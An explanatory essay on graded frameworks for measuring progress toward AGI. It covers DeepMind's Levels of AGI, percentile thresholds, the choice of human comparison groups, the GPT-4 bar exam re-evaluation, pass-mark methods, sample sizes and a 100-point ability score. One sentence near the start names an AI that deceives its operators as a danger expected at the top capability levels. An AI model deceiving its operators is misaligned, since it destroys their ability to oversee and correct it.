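# Grading AI Progress by Stages: Which Thresholds, Tasks and Percentages Would a Framework of AGI Have to Fix?

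## What is a graded framework of AGI, and what does the best-known one leave undecided?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and therefore about whether any system qualifies. A graded framework of AGI sorts AI systems into ordered levels of capability, so that people can assess how much progress a system represents as well as whether it is AGI. The best-known is "Levels of AGI", which researchers at Google DeepMind first circulated in 2023. It takes its name from the subtitle of *Position*, a 2024 conference paper in which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out the levels and several questions they had not answered. They last revised the text in September 2025.

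Proposals to grade AGI by levels arose from disagreement over how to define it. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology to mean systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss many topics and attempt many tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists further definitions, including one that requires better performance than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. People who hold these views can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also call AGI a "constantly moving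 goalpost" because the criteria shift once machines master a task that seemed to require human intellect.

Morris and colleagues respond by placing the rival definitions at different levels of one scale, modeled on the scale engineers use for driving automation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition falls at the lowest level of general AI, several academic definitions fall one level higher, and OpenAI's falls near the top. The disagreement then becomes one about which level a speaker has in mind. Levels are also useful to governments. Morris and colleagues expect large-scale job displacement at a middle level and the most extreme dangers, such as an AI that deceives its operators, mainly at the top two, so a policy that waits for a single finish line would miss the problems that come before it. But a scale also gives people several borders to argue about instead of one.

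### Performance, generality and percentiles

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at a given level of performance. One can be high while the other is low. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but does only arithmetic. An eighteen-year-old in a first office job can write letters, book trains, calm an angry customer and learn the filing system within a week, all adequately but not brilliantly. For Morris and colleagues, AGI needs both the calculator's high performance and the office worker's breadth.

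Judging breadth requires a task set, the collection of tasks that count. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, such as a driving test. A raw score on a benchmark means little until one knows how people do on it. A percentile provides that comparison by giving the percentage of a reference group that the system outperforms. A runner who finishes ahead of 90 of the 100 other people in a town fun run is at the 90th percentile, but the same time might put her at the 30th in a race of club athletes. A percentile also differs from a percentage score. Someone who scores 95 percent on an easy spelling test can rank near the bottom if nearly everybody else got every word right.

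*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes how to place an AI system in this way. Testers give a large sample of people the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. They score the people and the system, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats.

### The levels

The framework is a grid. Its columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its rows are levels of performance.

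| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based language program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none |
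| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | above all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; the chess program Stockfish | none; a system here would be artificial superintelligence |

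A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches over most tasks. A Competent AGI must therefore match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and may be Expert or even Superhuman at some of them. "Skilled" adults are those who have the skill being tested, so for writing English, only adults who are literate and fluent in English count. The name "Emerging AGI" can mislead, because Morris and colleagues think that the Competent level best matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

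In September 2023 they judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall. That rating is now out of date. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Google DeepMind, report that recent AI runs have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. They still don't announce AGI, which they take to mean Competent AGI, because they consider current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". The consultancy Forrester reaches the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, using criteria that it wrote down in August 2025. Without an agreed benchmark, neither side can show the other to be wrong.

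Grading AI systems is difficult partly because their abilities are so uneven, or "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored in about the top 3 percent of an expert comparison group on a 2025 mathematics contest, but in about the bottom 16 percent of people on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on the puzzles. The example covers only two tests and assumes that human scores follow a bell curve, but it shows how a single label can hide large differences in ability. The 2023 framework already called for developers to publish the mixture of levels behind a system's rating.

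The grid also divides generality less finely than performance, with five grades of performance for AI and only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that these degrees depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse the tasks are. Morris and colleagues' paper rates autonomy, meaning how much a system does without human direction, on a separate scale that does not affect the system's level.

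The grid rests on six principles, four of which constrain anyone who tries to fill it in. Morris and colleagues grade capabilities, not processes, so a system needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thinking to reach any level. They count both cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, which draw on a system's grasp of its own abilities. Physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required, so a system could be AGI without passing a test such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen. They grade potential, not deployment, so a system that could do a job qualifies even if the law keeps it out of the workplace. Finally, they want realistic tasks that people value outside the laboratory, even where artificial ones would be easier to mark.

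Grading a system's potential can conflict with grading how it performs in realistic use. The paper rates DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its pictures, but says it may be only Competent in practice because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. It concludes that benchmarks should approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance". That is hard to reconcile with grading potential, and a tester would have to decide whose prompts to use.

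### What Morris and colleagues left open

The percentiles deal with performance. The paper also raises, but does not answer, three questions about generality: which tasks make up the task set, what proportion of them a system must master to reach a given level, and whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, are compulsory at certain levels. A school that issues a leaving certificate has to make similar decisions about which subjects count, how many a pupil must pass, and whether a pupil who fails mathematics can still get the certificate.

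These choices can change a system's level even when the system itself stays the same. Suppose a system at least matches the median skilled adult on 80 out of 100 tasks. It is a Competent AGI if "most tasks" means more than half, but only Emerging if it means at least 90 percent. If testers then add 100 tasks similar to those it does well, and it passes all of them, its score rises to 180 out of 200 and it meets the stricter rule too. But if they also make learning new skills compulsory, and that is one of the 20 tasks it failed, it returns to Emerging.

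Morris and colleagues decline to say what proportion of tasks a system must master to count as general, and their hints range from "most tasks" to "a very high percentage". They also ask which tasks should be compulsory, but they seem to have part of an answer already, since they describe metacognitive abilities as "key prerequisites" for generality in their principles. They do not say which tests would show those abilities, or how well a system would have to do on them.

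They chose not to propose a benchmark because the work is immensely complex and they wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to take part. Even with wide consultation, nobody can list everything that a sufficiently general intelligence could do, so they want a "living" benchmark with a procedure for devising and agreeing on new tasks. Testers would keep looking for things that people can typically do and the system cannot. A system that still passed most of the tasks, including new ones, would earn its level for practical purposes, on the assumption that any undiscovered failures are too peculiar to matter.

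This seems a reasonable way to handle an endless list, but it makes the grade depend on how hard and how imaginatively the testers search. It also weakens comparisons over time, because systems tested years apart would have faced different tasks. Someone would have to manage the changes, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds no established procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Benchmark selection, certification and revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

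Google DeepMind's own later papers confirm that the gap remains. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the original framework, call it a "first step" and write that no clear framework exists for measuring progress toward AGI. Genewein and colleagues ask which tasks and which humans to use, but leave both questions outside the scope of their work.

The framework only partly settles which humans AI systems should be compared with. It compares them with an unskilled person at Level 1, skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, and all of humanity at Level 5. But it justifies DALL-E 2's Expert rating by noting that the model makes better pictures than most people can draw, which is a comparison with the general public rather than with people who can draw. Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the comparison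 group.

Morris and colleagues also do not say how often a system must succeed at a task, although one of their objections to calling the chatbots of 2023 AGI is that a model may write code or do mathematics and yet be "not reliably correct". Burnell and colleagues point out that a system can produce wildly different results when it attempts the same task several times. Without a required success rate, it is unclear whether a system that books the right flight nine times in ten counts as able to book flights.

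A framework also has to settle what help to allow, for the people as well as for the machine. Morris and colleagues would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative, but they leave the decision open for other tasks. An AI system gets its own aids from its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Burnell and colleagues would grade the whole system, built-in tools included, though they acknowledge that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of internet search once the system can go online. At a minimum, they want the same tools for the people who supply the human baseline, the measured human results on the same tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues instead compare the bare model with unaided people, which they call a simplification.

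The last unsettled matter is whether the tests are valid for AI. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it claims to measure. Morris and colleagues warn that many of the tests psychologists designed for people may lack this validity for computing systems. A person who scores well on a planning test can probably organise a house move, but according to Burnell and colleagues, researchers have yet to establish whether the same score indicates anything similar about an AI system.

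Anyone who wants to turn a grid of this kind into a working measure therefore has to fix:

- the reference group, and the percentile at which each level begins;
- the task set, and whether to draw it from the psychology of human intelligence, from paid work or from unfamiliar problems;
- the share of tasks that a system must pass, and any that are compulsory;
- how reliably it must pass them, and with how much help;
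- how to check that a level predicts anything outside the test, and who may revise the scheme when it does not.

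## Which people should a system be compared with, and at what percentile?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4, released that March, a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the test that US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. It puts that score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, and the previous model, GPT-3.5, at about the 10th. Google DeepMind's Expert level begins at the 90th percentile. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its result is still a useful example because the same 298 points can place it at three different levels, depending on which people it is compared with.

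### One score, four percentiles

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace the source of OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI cited no source. In a footnote to an early draft of their paper, the researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration". One chart that fits is Illinois's for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

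Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, there were 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. Repeaters score much lower, and the median on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore looked up GPT-4's score on a July chart. He then estimated its percentile among first-time takers, assuming their scores follow a bell curve. He used the official average of 287.6 and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. Finally, he compared GPT-4 only with people who had passed.

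| People compared | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays | Level on the DeepMind grid for the whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th | on the border of Expert |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th | Competent |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | Competent |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | below Competent |

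The last row can be calculated from the one above it. Out of every 100 first-time takers, GPT-4 outscores about 62, and about 31 of those 62 scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Excluding those 31 leaves 69 people, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of them, or 45 percent. The paper's abstract gives 48 percent, but the tables give 45, which matches this calculation.

These are estimates, and the essay column is the least reliable. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result almost exactly, but he doubts its essay marks. The graders were lawyers with no reported training as bar examiners, and they compared the answers with published "good" answers instead of using the official marking guide.

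The correct row depends on what OpenAI wanted to claim. "Top 10 percent" is about right for people who sat the exam one February. But many readers probably took it to mean that GPT-4 was better than 90 percent of lawyers, and the last row is the closest available test of that claim. The last row also seems to be the right one for the comparison with skilled adults that Morris and colleagues require, and by that measure GPT-4 would have fallen just short of Competent at this exam.

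Even that result depends on which score counts as having the skill. If the pass mark were 260 instead of 270, the same calculation would put GPT-4 at about the 51st percentile of those who passed, which would make it Competent after all. At 280, it would drop to about the 35th. A framework that compares systems with "skilled adults" therefore has to set a pass mark as well as a percentile.

Percentiles also magnify small differences in the middle of the range, where most people's scores are close together. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions first with a bare instruction, then with worked examples and detailed guidance. Its accuracy rose from 70.9 to 79.5 percent, which moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who had passed.

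### Four answers to "compared with whom?"

Morris and colleagues require a comparison with skilled adults, who are a different group for each task. Burnell and colleagues would use the same representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education for every task. They want to cover the full range of human ability but leave out children and people with less schooling, because real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually gain by adulthood and through formal education.

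These two rules can give opposite results. Suppose 10 adults in every 1,000 can read heart tracings, and a system reads them slightly better than the 990 who are guessing but worse than all 10 who know how. The system is at the 99th percentile of the general sample, which is Exceptional, but comes last when compared only with people who have the skill. A general sample works well for things nearly everyone does, such as remembering a story or following an argument, but it overstates a system's ability at specialist work. This matters because the abilities Burnell and colleagues want to test include legal and medical knowledge.

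Comparing systems with skilled adults creates a different problem. If the tasks include drafting contracts, reading scans and translating Korean, a Competent AGI has to match the median lawyer, radiologist and translator, which requires a much wider range of skills than any one person has. Yet Morris and colleagues also place Shane Legg's earlier definition at this level, and it requires only a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

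*A Definition of AGI* avoids this by taking a single "well-educated adult" as its standard. It counts abilities that such people frequently have and excludes their combined knowledge and skills, because a system that matched those would be "economy-level AI", not human-level AI. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a machine as capable as a person. But to apply the definition, someone checks by hand whether the system can do a list of tasks, without testing a sample of well-educated adults. GPT-5's score of 57 percent is therefore a share of the available marks, not a percentile, and it doesn't show how many well-educated adults would score 100.

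The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, uses the 90th-percentile professional as its standard. It is easier to check whether someone works in a profession than whether they have a skill. But this standard is much higher than it may sound. If 1 adult in 200 works in a profession, and nobody outside it is as good as its top tenth, only 1 adult in 2,000 meets the standard. It is also hard to locate, because few professions rank their members on a common test once they have qualified. Even where everyone takes the same licensing exam, as lawyers do, the scores measure skill at the exam, which is not necessarily skill at the job.

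Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, also propose comparing AI with the whole world population. Nobody can test a fair sample of humanity on every benchmark, so they use language models to estimate how the world would do, given the results of a known group and a description of its members. To check this method, they gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and compared the models' predictions for the full sample with its known results.

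The models' estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, but by 12 to 16 points on school mathematics and science questions from dozens of countries. On the school questions, the subgroups' raw results tracked the full sample more closely (a correlation of about 0.83) than the models' adjusted estimates did (around 0.5 to 0.7). Romero and colleagues treat this as a problem that better technology can plausibly overcome. For now, the method works worst where populations differ most, and a comparison with the whole world would depend on those cases.

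The right comparison group depends on the question. A system should be compared with radiologists to find out whether it could take over their work, but with ordinary adults if the question is whether it can remember a conversation as well as people do. A framework could use both groups if it named the group beside every percentile and fixed in advance which group each task would use.

### What do 50, 90 and 99 rest on?

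Morris and colleagues give no reason for starting their levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, which are round numbers. One possible rationale is that each level corresponds to how many people an employer would have to try out to find one as good as the system. The best of *n* people picked at random from a group falls on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up it, so one person falls on average at the 50th percentile, the best of nine at the 90th, and the best of 99 at the 99th. This makes the numbers easier to picture, but it doesn't explain why an expert should be the best of nine people and not the best of four, which would put the cut-off at the 80th percentile.

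Levels that look evenly spaced may be separated by different numbers of points. On Martínez's bell curve for first-time bar candidates, the 50th percentile is at about 288 points, the 90th at 332 and the 99th at 369, so going from Competent to Expert takes 44 more points and from Expert to Exceptional only 37. On some other tests, even the highest mark is below the Expert level. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark in AP Biology, an advanced exam for US high-school students, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows it at only the 85th percentile because 15 percent of students get that mark too.

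Percentiles can also mislead when a framework requires them on several abilities at once. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten of their broad abilities would match at least half of their sample. That is true of each ability separately, but most people are above the median on some abilities and below it on others. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but still far below half.

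### How examiners set a pass mark

Schools and licensing bodies were setting passing standards long before AI researchers were. In a teaching module, the US National Council on Measurement in Education, or NCME (2025), describes a passing score as the lowest score at which an examinee counts as competent or receives a license, and cites histories that trace such standards back more than 2,000 years. Many early researchers on passing scores treated the right score as a quantity that already exists, like the average height of a population, and that a good enough method would find. If they were right, different methods should give roughly the same score.

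In the Angoff method, each judge on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. The sum of these chances is the judge's pass mark. If a judge's estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the candidate should get 1.8 out of 3, so that judge's pass mark is 60 percent. The examiners then average the judges' pass marks. According to *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination*, this was the most popular method for multiple-choice tests by the 1990s. Its basic flaw is that judges find it practically impossible to estimate the chances.

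In the contrasting-groups method, people who know the candidates sort them into those who are competent and those who are not, without using the test. Examiners then compare the two groups' scores and choose the score that best separates them, according to a 2016 presentation by the European Union of Medical Specialists (UEMS). The result can depend on the mix of candidates. *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods*, by researchers at the US testing organisation ETS, compared methods in eight schools and found that the contrasting-groups pass mark changed with the ratio of pupils who had mastered the subject to pupils who had not. For example, if 90 of 100 pupils are competent, a mark that is slightly too high wrongly fails many of them, while one that is slightly too low wrongly passes only a few of the other 10, so examiners can reduce the number of mistakes by lowering the mark.

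The methods often give different pass marks for the same test. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2018), six professors used four methods to set a pass mark for one 250-question exam. The Angoff method gave 71.27 out of 100. The bookmark method, in which judges go through the questions in order of difficulty and mark where a just-competent candidate would start to fail, gave 64.49. The Ebel method, in which judges sort the questions by difficulty and importance, gave 62.2. The Hofstee method, in which judges name the highest and lowest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, gave 62. The highest and lowest results differ by about 23 questions, and the Angoff mark was above 70, the highest pass mark the same professors had said they would accept.

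*Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* found an even wider range, 20.2 percent, between the results of four methods in a clinical skills assessment. A panel can also change its own mark from one round to the next. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, judges used a simpler version of the Angoff method to set a mark for a Korean medical licensing exam, and over five rounds their mark fell from 67.8 to 61.9 percent of the 320 questions.

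Changing the method for setting a pass mark may matter more than changing the judges. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, a faculty panel set a mark of 64.67 percent and a panel of language models set one of 64.48 percent. The same 21 of 73 students failed under both. But the Cohen method, which bases the mark on how well the best students did, gave a mark of 68.20 percent, under which 26 students failed.

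Some studies find that two methods agree, but *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* concludes from the literature that different methods mostly give different marks. It quotes the measurement specialist Robert Brennan, who saw "little logical or empirical justification" for expecting them to converge. If he is right, there is no true boundary between Competent and Expert. Whoever sets the boundary is making a policy decision and can reasonably choose the 90th percentile, but they should say what the choice is for and show how many systems would change level at the 85th or 95th.

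The contrasting-groups method suggests one improvement. Testers could ask employers which of their staff they would trust to do a task unsupervised, give all the staff the same test as the AI system, and start the Competent level at the score that best separates the trusted from the rest, instead of at the 50th percentile. The cut-off would then reflect a judgement that employers already make, though it would also reflect their prejudices. Because of the ETS result, testers would have to fix the mix of trusted and untrusted staff in advance.

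### How many people does a test need?

Suppose testers want to know whether a system belongs at the 99th percentile and recruit 100 people at random from the reference group. Each person has a 99 percent chance of being below that percentile, so the chance that the sample includes nobody at or above it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the testers need about 299 people, compared with 29 for the 90th percentile.

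Even then, a rating near the top depends on very few people. A system whose true position is the 97th percentile is an Expert, and on average three people in a sample of 100 will beat it. But in about one sample in five, at most one person will, and the testers will rate it Exceptional. In the middle of the scale, a system exactly at the median will usually come out between the 40th and 60th percentiles in a sample of 100, so it is about equally likely to be rated Competent or Emerging.

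The choice of reference group affects how many people are needed. If a framework has 100 tasks and each needs its own group of 299 skilled adults, the total is 29,900 people, some of whom will be rare specialists who may be hard to recruit. With the single general group that Burnell and colleagues prefer, the same 299 people could take all 100 tests, if they were willing.

No sample can show that a system has reached Level 5, which requires it to outperform 100 percent of humans. If a system beats everyone in a sample of *n* people, a standard rule of thumb is that up to 3/*n* of the whole group could still be better than it, with 95 percent confidence. That limit shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero. It is about 1 percent for 299 people and 3 in a million for a million people, which could still mean 24,000 better people in a world of eight billion. The best score in a sample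 is also a poor estimate of the best score in the world, because it can only rise as more people are added. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every ability, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

Claims of superhuman performance therefore need a different kind of evidence. In chess, decades of tournaments have identified the best players, so a program can play them and nobody has to sample the population. Morris and colleagues similarly base AlphaFold's Superhuman rating on a comparison with the world's top scientists. A system could also do something that people cannot do at all. But for most everyday tasks, such as calming an angry customer, no competition has identified the best people. A tester could honestly report, at most, that the system did better than everyone they could find, and the strength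 of that claim would depend on how thoroughly they had searched.

### The human baselines that exist

Most AI tests fall far short of these requirements. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found that 146 papers gave a human baseline and 305 did not. Where baselines exist, they are often poor. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small samples, samples of whoever was available, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no reporting of uncertainty. Romero and colleagues add that the people tested are often graduate students, the researchers' collaborators or paid online workers, and that they tend to come from rich Western countries.

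A single average is of limited use as a baseline for a graded framework. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields average about 70 percent. That average shows whether a system does better than a typical expert, but without the individual scores nobody can tell whether the 90th percentile, where the Expert level begins, is at 75 percent or 95.

An average can also hide differences in consistency. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* that claims of expert-level AI rest mainly on average benchmark scores. They compared a leading language model with human experts on a task that involved writing code to analyse data. The experts did better on average on a range of measures, and their results varied less. They tested only one model on one task, so the study doesn't refute every claim of expert-level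 performance, but it shows the value of recruiting experts and publishing the spread of their scores.

Better reporting would take little effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers who call these people experts have to specify their field of expertise. They also have to describe any important differences between the test the people took and the one the AI took. If they have no human baseline, they have to explain why. A framework of AGI could adopt these rules almost unchanged. With this information, readers could have quickly spotted the problem with the February bar exam.

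Testers also have to decide which resources the human test-takers may use. The bar exam is closed-book for humans, but as Martínez points out, GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it was in effect taking the exam open-book. Giving the humans a law library might make the comparison fairer, and it would be more realistic, since lawyers look things up.

The choice of tools, which Morris and colleagues leave open, matters most when the tools include AI. If people may use the system under test, they can tie with it by copying its answers and beat it by correcting even one mistake, so the system can only outperform people who make its answers worse. Its percentile would then show whether human help still improves the result, which an employer considering automation would want to know. But it would be a bad measure of progress, because the human baseline would rise with every new release,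 and a much better system could get the same percentile as its predecessor. To track progress, it would make more sense to give people the ordinary tools of their trade as of a stated year and keep those tools the same in later tests. Testers who also want to know about automation can run a second group with current AI and report the two results separately.

### Percentiles or fixed standards?

An alternative is to drop percentiles and say what a system must be able to do. Examiners call this an absolute standard, as opposed to a relative one, which depends on how other people perform. A driving examiner, for example, passes everyone who can drive safely, whether that is all of the day's candidates or none of them.

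There is a good case for doing the same with AI. Being better than most people does not mean being good enough. A system could beat 90 percent of adults at multiplying eight-digit numbers without paper and still get most of the answers wrong. A system at the 20th percentile of airline pilots, on the other hand, might be safe. A system's percentile also changes when people's abilities do. If lawyers come to rely on AI and their unaided drafting gets worse, a system could rise from Competent to Expert without improving.

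But an absolute standard still needs a pass mark, and the Korean radiology professors' four methods produced different ones. Standards for different abilities are also hard to compare. Romero and colleagues point out that one could measure short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers someone can remember, but there is no obvious way to match that number to a level of metacognition. Without people as a common reference, "Level 3" could mark a much more exceptional ability on one scale than on another.

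Romero and colleagues' own results suggest that this is a real danger. They began with existing scales for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, each with written descriptions of levels from 0 to 5. As a rule of thumb, each step up was supposed to mean that a tenth as many people in the world could succeed. When they compared the levels with estimated human success rates, a step on the scale for volume, the amount of material in a task, cut the number of people who succeed by a factor of about 32. The factor was about 17 for attention, 7 for metacognition and 5 for knowledge, while a step on the comprehension scale made almost no difference. The estimates are rough, since they depend on language models and on few difficult questions, but the steps are so unequal that the same level on different scales clearly does not represent the same rarity of skill.

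AGI is defined by comparison with people, so a framework that ignored them would measure something else. A framework can compare systems with people and still use a fixed scale. Testers could give a set of tasks once to a large, named group of people, find the scores at the 50th and 90th percentiles, and keep those scores as the marks for each level. A machine could not then move up a level just because lawyers had lost their skills. James Watt similarly based horsepower on the work of a horse, but the unit stays the same however strong horses become. However, fixed marks apply only to tasks that people have already taken. The "living" benchmark that Morris and colleagues want would keep adding tasks, and testers would have to give each one to a few hundred people before anyone could say what counts as Expert on it.

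## Can the tasks be taken from the psychology of human intelligence?

Before selling an intelligence test, publishers give it to a large sample of people so that psychologists can turn any later score into a percentile. Research on the human mind also suggests which abilities to test, which might supply the task set that Morris and colleagues left open. Two groups have tried to build such a set this way, and their lists differ. *A Definition of AGI* starts from intelligence testing, while Burnell and colleagues start from psychology and neuroscience more broadly.

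### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The first list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The psychologist Raymond Cattell separated the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from the knowledge people build up over the years. His student John Horn added further abilities, and John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of sets of test results for a 1993 survey. Later researchers merged their schemes into this theory.

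All three relied on factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few hidden quantities behind many test scores. Suppose several hundred people take two verbal tests, vocabulary and general knowledge, and two spatial tests, mentally rotating shapes and mentally folding paper. People who do well on one test tend to do fairly well on the others, but scores are more closely related within each pair. Say the correlation is 0.64 within each pair and 0.32 between a verbal test and a spatial one, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

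Two hidden factors, one verbal and one spatial, can reproduce these numbers. If each test correlates 0.8 with its own factor, two tests of the same factor should correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the factors correlate 0.5 with each other, a verbal and a spatial test should correlate 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. A single general factor that correlates about 0.71 with each of the two factors would explain the 0.5 correlation between them, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

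Over a century of such analyses has produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze or linking a name to a face, at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* calls this the "most empirically validated model of human intelligence" and reports that almost all the major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards it by the 2000s. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop the theory. The paper cites two 2019 articles on the theory's limitations but does not describe their objections.

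The theory is a good guide to how people vary, but it may leave out abilities that a mind needs. Factor analysis works from differences between people, so it cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. For example, practically every adult who takes a vocabulary test on Monday remembers on Tuesday that they took one. A machine may lack this ability.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities from the theory and give each 10 points. They divide each ability into narrower ones worth 1 to 6 points, describe tasks for each, and add up the points a system earns. They count a system with 100 points as an AGI.

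| Ability | How the 10 points divide | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture: 2 each | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | letters 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus: 2 each | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, working out what others believe 2, planning 1, adapting to changed rules 1 | 0 | 7 |
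| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, gist 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perception 4, making images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
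| Speed | ten timed tasks: 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

At least 12 of the 30 points that separate the two models come from sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked, so part of the progress consists of new inputs. Under the definition, a well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth would lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing and 2 more for working memory, even though deafness doesn't make a person's intelligence any less general. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

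The long-term memory score is more informative. Neither model could retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI. In 2025 they thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100 points within a year.

### What counts as a pass

The appendices show how much the total depends on small decisions. To earn the 2 points for science, a system needs the top mark, often about the 80th percentile or better, in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the advanced exams that US high-school students take. A system that knows no physics can therefore get full marks for science. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this by saying they are testing for appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject.

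They test induction, which is discovering a rule from examples, with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker chooses the shape that completes a pattern. They keep two private sets and present the puzzles both as pictures and in words. In each form, a system scores 0 points below the human median, 1 from the median and 2 from the 90th percentile. To get full marks, it must therefore beat nine people in ten, whereas on the speed tasks it only has to match the average well-educated adult.

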